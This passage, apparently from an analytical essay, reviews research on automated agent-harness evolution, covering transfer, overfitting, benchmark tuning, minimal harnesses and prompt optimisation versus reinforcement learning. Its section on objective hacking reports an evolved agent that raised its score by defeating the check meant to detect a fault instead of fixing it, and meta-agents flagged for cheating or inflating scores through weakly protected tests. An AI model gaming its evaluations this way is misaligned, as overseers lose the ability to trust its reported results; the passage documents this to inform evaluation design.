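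In this study, the researchers divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average held-out score over three models was 63.2 both before and after the search. A test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, and five rounds is a short search, but the result gives no evidence that the harness improved.

A later version of the study adds a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on which redesign clearly helps. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and it scores agents by how efficiently they play compared with people. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents that could rewrite their own memory, skills and tools during play scored 77.5, while agents with a fixed harness and the same limit on actions scored 43.3. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The improvement was smaller on five long strategy and simulation games from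 another benchmark, EdgeBench, at 13.3% with Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4.

The study's explanation is that these games leave plenty of room for improvement, require adaptation and give constant, detailed feedback. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, may need little more than a command line and a capable model. The game-playing agents' work also differed from ordinary harness evolution, because each agent built tools for a single game and nobody expected them to work elsewhere. That is closer to Patel's idea of AI systems handcrafting a specialised solution to every problem than to a search for one good design.

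### More reliable, or able to do more?

An agent's average score can rise because it succeeds more often on tasks it could already do, or because it can do new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first *elicitation* and the second *expansion*. They tell them apart with pass@k, the expected share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

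pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One success in four attempts gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@2 of 50%.

Suppose one harness solves each of two tickets half the time, and another always solves the first ticket and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but after many attempts, the first harness will probably have solved both tickets, while the second will still have solved only one.

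Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the meta-agent. On LawBench, where the task is to name the criminal charges in a case, the optimised harness raised a 20-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) by 25 points, which put it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the basic harness. With 64 attempts per case, the gain over the small model's own baseline shrank to 3 points, and the larger model was 4 points ahead. The new harness solved seven cases that the old one never had and failed on four that the old one had solved, so most of the improvement came from eliciting answers the model could already produce with enough attempts.

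Optimising the harness did expand the set of questions the agent could solve when the harness controlled what information the model could get. For one question in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, the original harness never found the necessary article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for a name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. But across all the hard questions, coverage after 128 attempts was 70.7% before optimisation and between 70.7% and 73.2% afterwards. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search for a better harness with more hard questions included. The agent became more reliable on those questions, but coverage stayed at 73.2%.

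Elicitation is valuable to the retailer, which answers each complaint only once and saves money every day if it can make a cheap model as reliable as an expensive one. The lack of expansion matters more for the idea that agents will keep improving themselves, because that kind of search needs occasional successes on tasks the agents couldn't do before.

### Do evolved harnesses transfer?

Kim and colleagues also moved their text-classification harness to three new datasets and supplied labelled examples from each. Pass@1 rose slightly on two, but pass@64 fell on all three, by 6, 8 and 11 points. They traced part of the problem to a rule that picks a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. On a dataset of bank customers' questions, the rule picked a prompt suited to criminal charges, which allows several answers, even though each question had only one correct label.

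The gains can also disappear when the base model changes. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took harnesses evolved with a small model and ran them unchanged on two other models. They conclude that harnesses tuned to one model "mostly stop helping" with another. On software repair with Qwen3-Coder-480B, the starting harness scored 13.9%, while the harnesses from Meta-Harness and AHE scored 13.6% and 12.0%. With DeepSeek V3.2, the starting harness scored 28.1% and the evolved ones 26.9% and 24.4%. Evolved harnesses did even worse when the type of work changed. After being moved from software repair to Terminal-Bench, harnesses from four established search systems scored between 28.5% and 36.3%, against 37.1% for the starting harness.

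The main counterexample is *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which evolved a harness with GPT-5.4 on 50 SWE-bench tasks and tested it on the other 450. The score on those held-out tasks rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, compared with 54.7% for AHE. The same harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%.

The system's main safeguard is a rule against task-specific edits. The meta-agent may not mention a particular task, test or private piece of the code under repair, and it must state each lesson as a principle and specify when it applies. This rule alone raised the held-out score to 58.4%. Adding the agent's own complaints about its harness as feedback raised the score on the search tasks but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. A further step, which evolves code and instructions separately and merges the useful edits, raised the held-out score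 to 60.4%.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues' harnesses may have compensated for weaknesses of a small model that larger models don't share, whereas HarnessCompass moved its harness between two strong models. Both strong models started from a bare command line with extended reasoning turned off, which left room for general improvements. HarnessCompass also tested only one new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine had mixed results too, with one harness that transferred well and another that barely did.

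Poor transfer between models weakens the claim that search discovers generally good designs, but it may strengthen the commercial case for automation. Firms change base models often. If each change makes the old harness obsolete, a firm that can rerun a search in a few hours has an advantage over one whose engineers need weeks to retune the harness. HarnessCompass makes this argument for automation.

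### Why good agents are easy to harm

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, explain why improvements so often disappear with strong agents. Let p₀ be the original agent's success rate, r the share of its failures that a new harness rescues, and q the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. The change in the success rate is

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

A harness might fix 20% of an agent's failures but break 10% of its successes. If the retailer's agent started with a 40% success rate, it would gain 12 points and lose 4, for a net gain of 8. If it started at 80%, it would gain 4 points and lose 8, so the same edits would make it 4 points worse.

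Their experiments on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, fit this closely. They gave several search systems the same records from a separate set of tasks. Meta-Harness gained 12.7 points by fixing failures but lost 16.8 by causing new ones, so the score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. TransHarness gained about as much from fixes, 13.0 points, but reached 76.4%, almost entirely because it lost only 9.7 points to new failures.

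TransHarness compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and turns the differences into advice that appears only in certain situations. A separate check rejects advice that would appear almost everywhere or that depends on the original task's solution. TransHarness raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all twelve tests. These covered two benchmarks and three base models, each run in a simple harness and in its vendor's own harness. The method needed enough tasks to learn from. In one experiment, learning from 25 tasks lowered the score by 3.2 points, while learning from 100 raised it by 3.2.

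A search can break many tasks without anyone noticing. In the logs of 18 *VERSE* runs, the submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. Only one in ten of the failing tasks that the meta-agent expected to fix passed in the next round. Half of the changes in validation results disappeared on a rerun, so a meta-agent that trusts its scores too much will learn false lessons. Wang and colleagues therefore let the meta-agent try out an edit before submitting it. All four search systems improved when the meta-agent had this and other diagnostic tools and could revise its own working methods. Although all the training tasks were in Python, the best harness scored 37.7% on newer tasks in five programming languages, compared with 27.4% for the starting harness and 29.3% for the best system without the tools.

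A different remedy is to keep the search away from the benchmark. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, had people assemble 2,000 tasks from other sources and screened out close matches to the benchmarks. Their system improves five parts of the harness separately and gives priority to changes supported by several tasks. A search on 120 terminal tasks raised accuracy from 47.6% to 52.4% on Terminal-Bench and from 73.4% to 75.8% on SWE-bench. A search on software tasks raised Terminal-Bench accuracy by about two points. Wu and colleagues also report gains of roughly 2% to 5% when they switched to a different kind of task or base model.

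The people who invented these remedies also tested them, so the results need independent confirmation. They are still good evidence that evolved harnesses can generalise, though the gains on unfamiliar tasks are typically a few points, much less than on the tasks used for the search. People also designed the safeguards, including the list of forbidden edits, the division into parts and the thresholds for accepting advice, which fits Brooks's argument that learning systems still depend on human design.

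### When the score stops measuring success

An agent can overfit to regularities in the tasks, or it can exploit the scoring, which is called objective hacking. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of this when its researchers asked it to correct a fault in an agent's behaviour. One version got a better score by defeating the check that detected the fault, without correcting the fault.

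In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues flagged five of more than a hundred trials for cheating, and none of the five raised its test score. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on a well-guarded test that the meta-agents couldn't reach. AgentDiscover's test was less protected at first, and scores were inflated until the researchers restricted the agent's access. A firm that builds its test system quickly will probably start with similarly weak protection and risk the same inflated scores.

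Objective hacking limits how far the bitter lesson applies, because more computation helps a search only as long as its measure of success can be trusted. The first few rounds usually find real improvements, such as adding a missing tool or fixing a bug, because those are the easiest ways to raise the score. As these run out, a larger share of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit flaws in the tests, and more computation then raises the score without improving the agent. Chess programs never had this problem, because winning the game was the whole objective.

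Held-out tasks help, but a search that repeatedly uses the same validation tasks to choose between harnesses gradually adapts to them too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, so they keep a final test set that the search never uses. Letting AI write the tests doesn't solve the problem yet either, as the results of *AppSci-Bench* showed.

So when firms apply premise 1 to agents, that methods exploiting computation win in the long run, it holds only if the firm can keep producing trustworthy tests. In coding, that may be cheap. For refund decisions, the retailer has to pay staff to judge new cases, and cheaper chips don't reduce that cost.

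### Do human designers overfit too?

Human designers almost certainly overfit too. As *Meta-Harness* points out, teams that compete on a public leaderboard also tune their harnesses on it, only more slowly. Some public harnesses are tuned to particular benchmarks. The original AHE system includes a component that looks for them, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* switched that component off to avoid importing solutions already fitted to the test.

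Xia and colleagues' results contain a further hint. They ran three base models in a simple harness and in the vendor's own, more elaborate one:

| Base model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, simple harness | Terminal-Bench 2.1, vendor's harness | DeepSWE, simple harness | DeepSWE, vendor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 85.4% | 86.5% | 65.5% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 77.5% | 82.0% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
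| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.3% | 89.9% | 73.2% | 70.8% |

The vendors' harnesses did better than the simple harness in every comparison on Terminal-Bench, where many teams compete, and worse in every comparison on DeepSWE. This pattern would fit vendors tuning their products to the popular benchmark. It doesn't prove that they did, because the simple harness was a different program on each benchmark, and the one used on DeepSWE may suit that benchmark well. AI may also have written part of the vendors' code.

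Human engineers overfit too, but probably less than an automated search does. A team can try a few dozen variations in the time a search tries hundreds, so it has fewer chances to find one that scores well because of a quirk in the tests. Engineers also know things about the job that aren't in the test file, and most would notice if their language-model agent had stopped calling its language model. But a rule against task-specific edits is easier to enforce on a meta-agent than on a team whose bonus depends on a leaderboard.

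None of these studies applies Harness-Delta Attribution to improvements made by people. Someone could do so by treating Terminus 2 as the original harness and Terminus-KIRA, its hand-improved successor, as the evolved one. If most of KIRA's 11.8-point lead with Claude Opus 4.6 came from overfitting or extra computation, the low G of many machine designs would be a much weaker reason to keep human designers.

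A firm can run its own test without waiting for that experiment. The retailer receives new complaints every day, so it can freeze both designs and compare them on the following month's complaints, which neither its engineers nor the search could have used.

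## Do stronger models make elaborate harnesses unnecessary?

Another reading of the bitter lesson is that better base models gradually take over the work of harnesses, so a clever harness loses value whether engineers or a meta-agent designed it. The retailer might then gain more by renting next year's model and running it in a simple loop than by redesigning its agent.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine learning engineering, claims that "post-training ate the harness." Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a language model skills such as working as a coding agent. The paper's hypothesis is that models learn at this stage to choose what to try next, recover from a failed step and judge when a result is good enough, all of which a harness would otherwise have to organise. The paper connects this to Sutton's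 argument. A specialised harness may give a weak model a lead, but a stronger model in a basic harness tends to close the gap.

If that is right, premise 3 of the argument is in trouble, because the winning method would be to train a better model.

### How mini-SWE-agent works

The obvious test case is mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness of roughly 100 lines. It works like this:

1. The harness puts the task into a prompt template and sends it to the model.
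2. The model replies with a command for bash, a standard command-line program.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to a list of messages.
4. It sends the whole list back to the model. This continues until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches its limit on cost or steps.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, it has no helper agents, and its only safety controls are the two limits. It also never shortens the message list.

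To fix a bug, the model might search the code for a function name, print the file, change a line and run the tests, using one command for each step. A larger harness may have a separate tool for each, but bash can already do them all, and language models have seen many shell commands in training. When a command fails, the error message goes into the list and the model can try something else, so the harness needs no recovery routine. Guo and colleagues conclude that a harness's effectiveness depends more on its interface design than on how many features it has.

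This simplicity only works with a competent model. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses with very small models (0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters) on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. With mini-SWE-agent, 69% of runs ended without any of the required files, compared with 6% with Mingbird, a harness Wang and Huang built for small models. One of Mingbird's rules, which a frontier model rarely needs, stops the model from repeating the same action. Removing it lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

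Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Mingbird*, an earlier paper about the same harness, that small models lack "procedural control knowledge", such as knowing when a claim to have finished is false, and that larger models supply it themselves. They were testing their own product, and mini-SWE-agent assumes a model that can operate a command line unaided. Still, the failures are what one would expect if stronger models take over the harness's work.

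### Harnesses converge on software repair

The June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues collects SWE-bench Verified results for many combinations of model and harness. The score of mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Over roughly the same period, the choice of harness came to matter less. Across harnesses, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Opus 4 and 4.5.

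The second range mixes two models, which makes it less informative than it looks. The 73.2% comes from SWE-agent with Opus 4, while the other scores in that range come from Opus 4.5. The survey also lists 67.6% for mini-SWE-agent with Opus 4, and including it would widen the range considerably. A fairer comparison is between mini-SWE-agent and the best other open harness listed for the same model.

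The benchmark's ceiling is another problem, because a strong agent has few failures left to fix. The gap in points therefore shrinks as models improve, even if the harness stays just as useful. Absorption should also reduce the *share* of failures that the better harness removes. The last two columns below show that share, calculated from the survey's scores.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Best other open harness | Gap in points | Share of failures removed | Share if flawed problems are unsolvable |
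|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium reasoning | 74.4% | 77.6% | 3.2 | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% | 12% |

The last column assumes that no agent can solve the roughly 82 problems in which OpenAI found faults, which makes the highest possible score about 84%. This assumption is crude, since a model that has memorised the original fix can solve a flawed problem, but it changes the trend. The share of remaining failures that the richer harness removed falls steadily without the assumption, but with it stays at about a third until Opus 4.5 with extended thinking.

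Both rows for Opus 4.5 use the same score for the richer harness, which may have been run at the reasoning setting of only one row or of neither. If the comparison is roughly fair, letting the model think longer closed most of the richer harness's lead. That would be the kind of absorption the hypothesis predicts, but one model is weak evidence for it.

Harder benchmarks leave room for a better harness to score higher. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a much more elaborate coding harness, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The gap between their scores narrowed as Qwen's models improved from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. About two thirds of the tasks were still unsolved, so a ceiling on scores can't explain why the two harnesses did nearly the same.

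But the trend rose before it fell. OpenCode helped little with DeepSeek-R1, more with DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, and hardly at all with V4-Pro. Perhaps a model needs a certain level of ability to use richer tools well, and a higher level to do without them.

*What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* (2026) compares Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code sends the most text to the model at every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends the least. On a set of hard tasks with seven models, each harness came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. On a larger pool of tasks with four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

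The same seems to hold when AI designs the agents. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the best AI-designed agents were mostly simple loops and voting schemes.

### Stronger models can still depend on their harness

The main evidence on the other side comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his predictions before collecting the data. One of them was that the most capable models would depend least on their harness. Five models answered questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts per question in each of three harnesses:

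- ReAct is the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles. It plans the work, carries out the plan, and then checks the answer and can ask for more work.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

These are the scores on the harder questions (Level 2). They leave out runs affected by a software fault that hit only Anthropic's models. The last two columns are in percentage points.

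| Base model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

Opus 4.7, the most capable of the Anthropic models, had the largest gap, at 28 points, which contradicts the prediction. But on the easier Level 1 questions, the prediction held among the Anthropic models, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

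The 28 points don't measure the value of planning alone, because the ReAct harness also had different tools. Starace acknowledges that it had no text editor and that the model had to operate a web browser, whereas the other two harnesses had a search tool. Those two harnesses, which both used planning, had identical tools, so only the comparison between them isolates the effect of the workflow's structure. Haiku scored 26 points lower with its worse workflow than with its better one, while Opus scored only one point lower. For Anthropic's models, this comparison therefore supports convergence, although the experiment's headline result suggests the opposite. Gemini's gap of 11 points is less consistent with convergence.

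Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode turned off, partly to control costs. That probably made written plans more useful than they would be to a firm that leaves reasoning on.

A different kind of exception appears in a benchmark of tasks that a research intern might do. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested three harnesses with several models. With MiniMax-M2.7, a weaker model, the scores lay between 56.1% and 58.1%. With Claude Opus 4.7, they spread out:

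| Harness | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.1% | 62.2% |
| Hermes Agent | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.8% | 68.3% |

Wang and colleagues infer that an over-engineered harness can limit a strong model's performance. If so, the choice of harness matters more as models improve, but the best choice is the simplest one, whether a person or a meta-agent designs it.

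The evidence for this is weak. The benchmark has only 82 tasks, so when both harnesses run Opus 4.7, mini-SWE-agent's lead over Claude Code amounts to about five tasks. Qwen-3.6-Plus scored well below Opus 4.7, but its scores varied by 5.1 points across the same harnesses and were highest in Hermes Agent. Agents also finished almost all the tasks in under ten minutes, which suits a harness that never shortens its message list. And the simplest harness didn't do best on every task. In one, the agent had to review a paper with fabricated data, and only Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed that the last digits of all the results were identical.

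Scores differ more between harnesses on Terminal-Bench. Guo and colleagues examined 20 models on version 2.0, each with results from at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a harness called TongAgents. GPT-5 did clearly worse in a minimal harness, scoring 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

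But more elaborate harnesses didn't reliably help either. Claude Code, one of the most elaborate in use, scored lowest of any harness with Opus 4.6, at 58.0%. The entries come from a public leaderboard, so the gaps partly reflect different settings and how hard each team tuned its harness.

### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking difference is on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the "Standard" harness, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. In the "Provider Adapter" harness, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

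The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. It gives no guidance on how to play. The Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move and leaves it only limited notes. Losing that reasoning matters a lot in a game whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. A model that works out more about a game has more to lose when the harness discards its reasoning.

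More thinking in the Standard harness didn't make up for the lost context. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

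OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize itself ran the later test of Astra.

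This is strong evidence that a good enough model doesn't make its harness irrelevant. It is much weaker evidence for elaborate harnesses, and no evidence that AI has to design them. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the retained reasoning, so neither the retailer's engineers nor its meta-agent could rebuild this feature. OpenAI had already designed it, and the retailer could only switch it on, using two settings.

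### What a better model can replace

These results conflict less if we distinguish instructions about how to work from the means of doing the work. Planners, critics and fixed sequences of steps are instructions of this kind. A strong model often plans, checks its work and chooses its next steps without being told, and the instructions may then hinder it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier evidence that prompting strategies for software work can become less useful, or even harmful, as models improve.

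Tools, memory and context management determine what information the model receives and what it can do. A better model can use them better, but it can't infer the contents of an order record that the harness never fetched. On ARC-AGI-3, the missing information was the model's own earlier thinking. On GAIA, the difference in tools may account for much of Opus 4.7's gain, though Starace's experiment can't separate the effect of tools from that of planning.

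Software repair is an unusually favourable case for a minimal harness because the interface already exists. Programmers spent decades making files, tests and version history accessible from a command line, and mini-SWE-agent gives the model all of that. Websites are harder for an agent to use. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Guo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in one harness and 71.6% in another. The two results come from separate reports, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. But a web harness needs rules for how to present a page and which clicks to allow, and a command-line tool alone doesn't provide them.

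The effect of a harness also depends on how much room is left for improvement. No harness can add much on questions that a model almost always gets right, which may be why Opus 4.7 hardly benefited from planning at GAIA's easier level. Tasks can also be so hard that every harness fails. Wang and Huang found that these limits could make the effect of the harness appear to rise or fall with model size, and concluded that their results from four models were not enough to establish a trend. They also describe a ten-model comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, apparently *Beyond the Model*, in which more capable models benefited less from the fuller harness on software repair but more on open-ended work in a code repository.

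For the retailer's agent, the distinction might look like this:

| Part of the harness | Could a better model replace it? |
|---|---|
| Instruction to write a plan before replying | Probably |
| Second model call that checks the reply against the policy | Perhaps, if the model makes few errors or checks its own work |
| Tool that looks up the order | No, because the model has no other access to the data |
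| History of the customer's earlier complaints | No, although the model could choose what to keep |
| 200-dollar limit on refunds | No, because the limit exists whether or not the model is competent |

Like the refund limit, much harness code does things that benchmarks mostly don't measure. Barbaste and colleagues argue that production harnesses differ from mini-SWE-agent mainly in safety, recovery, cost management and the ability to add extensions, and much less in whether they complete tasks. A firm may therefore need a large harness long after a hundred lines of code are enough for a good benchmark score.

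For premise 3, this means the benefit of designing better workflows is probably shrinking, at least in coding. A firm whose engineers stuck with a simple loop for coding would lose little accuracy compared with a rival that had an elaborate machine-made harness. The remaining benefits come from giving the model better access to information, preserving its work over long tasks and reducing cost, and harness evolution can help with all three. Cost may be the most durable reason to use it, because one harness can send far more text to the model than another that solves the same tasks. Wang and Huang cite a study of software agents in which accuracy depended mostly on the model, but the harness changed the cost by a factor of up to 2.6.

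Stronger models also make some previously useful parts of a harness unnecessary, and nobody can tell which parts from the code alone. Whenever the retailer changes its base model, it can switch off the planner, the checker and any other workflow step one at a time, and rerun its tests each time. A meta-agent could run these trials overnight, but an engineer could also do it with a short script.

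## Will end-to-end training replace explicit agent design?

As models improve generally, they take over some functions of the harness. Developers can also pursue this shift directly through end-to-end training, which puts planning and tool use into the model's weights.

Agent builders can now use versions of both of Sutton's scalable methods, search and learning. Harness evolution searches over code and text that people can read and edit. *Reinforcement learning* changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and produces no explicit workflow. The bitter lesson could be read as predicting either one for agents.

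### Two ways to learn the same task

HotpotQA, the test that requires combining facts from several articles, shows the difference. Suppose a question names a song and asks about the album it appeared on. The agent has to search for the song, read the result and then search for the album, and the second query is harder to write than the first.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve such an agent by rewriting its prompts. Their starting prompt for the second query was a single line, which told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA then repeats four steps:

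1. It picks an earlier version of the prompts from a pool, choosing among those that hold the best score on at least one validation question.
2. It runs the agent on a few training questions and keeps the full text of each attempt, with written feedback on what went wrong.
3. A language model reads this record, works out which instruction was at fault and rewrites one prompt.
4. If the new version does better on the same few questions, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to the pool.

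GEPA leaves the agent's code alone. A system that may edit code, such as Meta-Harness, could also add a third search.

The reinforcement learning method in their comparison is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples several attempts at the same question and gives each a reward r, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *advantage* of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

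where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes the words and tool calls in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

| | Evolving prompts with GEPA | Reinforcement learning with GRPO |
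|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text of the instructions | The model's weights |
| Signal | The full record of an attempt, plus written feedback | One reward per attempt, compared with the group |
| Trial runs on HotpotQA | 6,871 | 24,000 |
| What a person can read afterwards | About a page of instructions | Transcripts of the agent's behaviour, but no rule that explains it |
| Use with another base model | Copy the text and test it | Train again |

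### Agents trained end to end

OpenAI's deep research, launched in February 2025, is the best-known early case of end-to-end training. The agent browses the web for several minutes and writes a report with sources. OpenAI said it trained the agent with reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks, and credited this training for the agent's ability to plan a search and backtrack when a lead failed.

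Researchers have since trained small open models to do similar work, but the training takes considerable skill. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE, under otherwise equal conditions. Training with GRPO frequently collapsed, while training with PPO or REINFORCE stayed stable. Yet GRPO did better than PPO on questions that need several searches.

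More recent commercial cases are narrower. The finance company Ramp trained FastAsk, an agent that retrieves information from financial spreadsheets and that other agents can call. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that FastAsk is 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but Prime Intellect sells the training platform Ramp used, and speed doesn't show how good the answers are. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two people from Prime Intellect, predicts that winning applications will run on models post-trained for their workflow, which would also help Prime Intellect's sales.

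Training can also produce a better designer of explicit harnesses. *JIT-Agent* trains a model to write harnesses, and *Harness R1* trains a nine-billion-parameter model to patch the harness of another agent, whose weights stay frozen. In both systems, the harness remains code that an engineer can read.

### Does evolving prompts beat reinforcement learning?

Agrawal and colleagues claim it can, with far fewer trial runs. These are their test scores with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each task.

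| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
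| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. On average, GEPA's total budget of runs was about a sixth of GRPO's.

This is good evidence that optimizing prompts improves agents faster, but much weaker evidence that it makes them better in the end. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, and the comparison stopped at 24,000 runs, while Agrawal and colleagues observe that recent projects typically use up to hundreds of thousands. The bitter lesson is about which method keeps improving as computation grows, and a comparison this short can't settle that. AIME may offer a hint, because reinforcement learning already won there. The agent has no documents to find on that task, and an instruction can do little to improve the model's reasoning.

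Later tests qualify the claim. GEPA needs a minimum budget. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, 15 of 21 GEPA runs with 250 model calls returned the original five-word prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews other comparisons and finds no general winner. It cites one study in which a simpler prompt search was competitive but GRPO did better on some tasks, and another in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes. Its explanation is that a short instruction is enough for some tasks, while others need behaviour that a prompt search may never find.

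*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested harness search, training and a combination of both on the same small models. Its results seem at first to reverse GEPA's. The table shows how Qwen3-4B performed on ToolHop, which requires chains of tool calls, and on a question-answering set drawn from HotpotQA and a similar benchmark.

| Method | ToolHop | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 41.0 | 34.3 |
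| Best of five earlier harness-search systems | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| GRPO | 49.7 | 39.7 |
| HarnessForge, model training only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| HarnessForge, harness evolution only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| HarnessForge, both | 52.8 | 42.0 |

GRPO clearly beat the five earlier systems, including Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search. But all five did worse than the original agent on question answering, so they were weak baselines, perhaps because the model was too small to operate the workflows they found. HarnessForge's own harness search, with GPT-5.5 as the meta-agent, did about as well as GRPO on both tasks. The choice of search system therefore mattered more than whether to use search or training.

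### Training the model and the harness together

HarnessForge gets its best results by both redesigning the agent's harness and training weights. In each of three rounds, the meta-agent traces failures to the agent's planning, tools or memory and proposes new harnesses. The system keeps the best two and trains a small set of extra weights for each on successful attempts it has already recorded. People built the original harness, and the meta-agent may edit only its planning, tools and memory.

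The trained model and its harness come to depend on each other. On API-Bank, another test of tool use, the final pair succeeded on 77.2% of tasks. The final harness averaged 71.9% with models from earlier rounds, and the final model averaged 71.1% in earlier harnesses, both only slightly above the original pair's 69.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls it "brain-body mismatch" when a model can't work its harness properly or the harness prevents the model from using its abilities.

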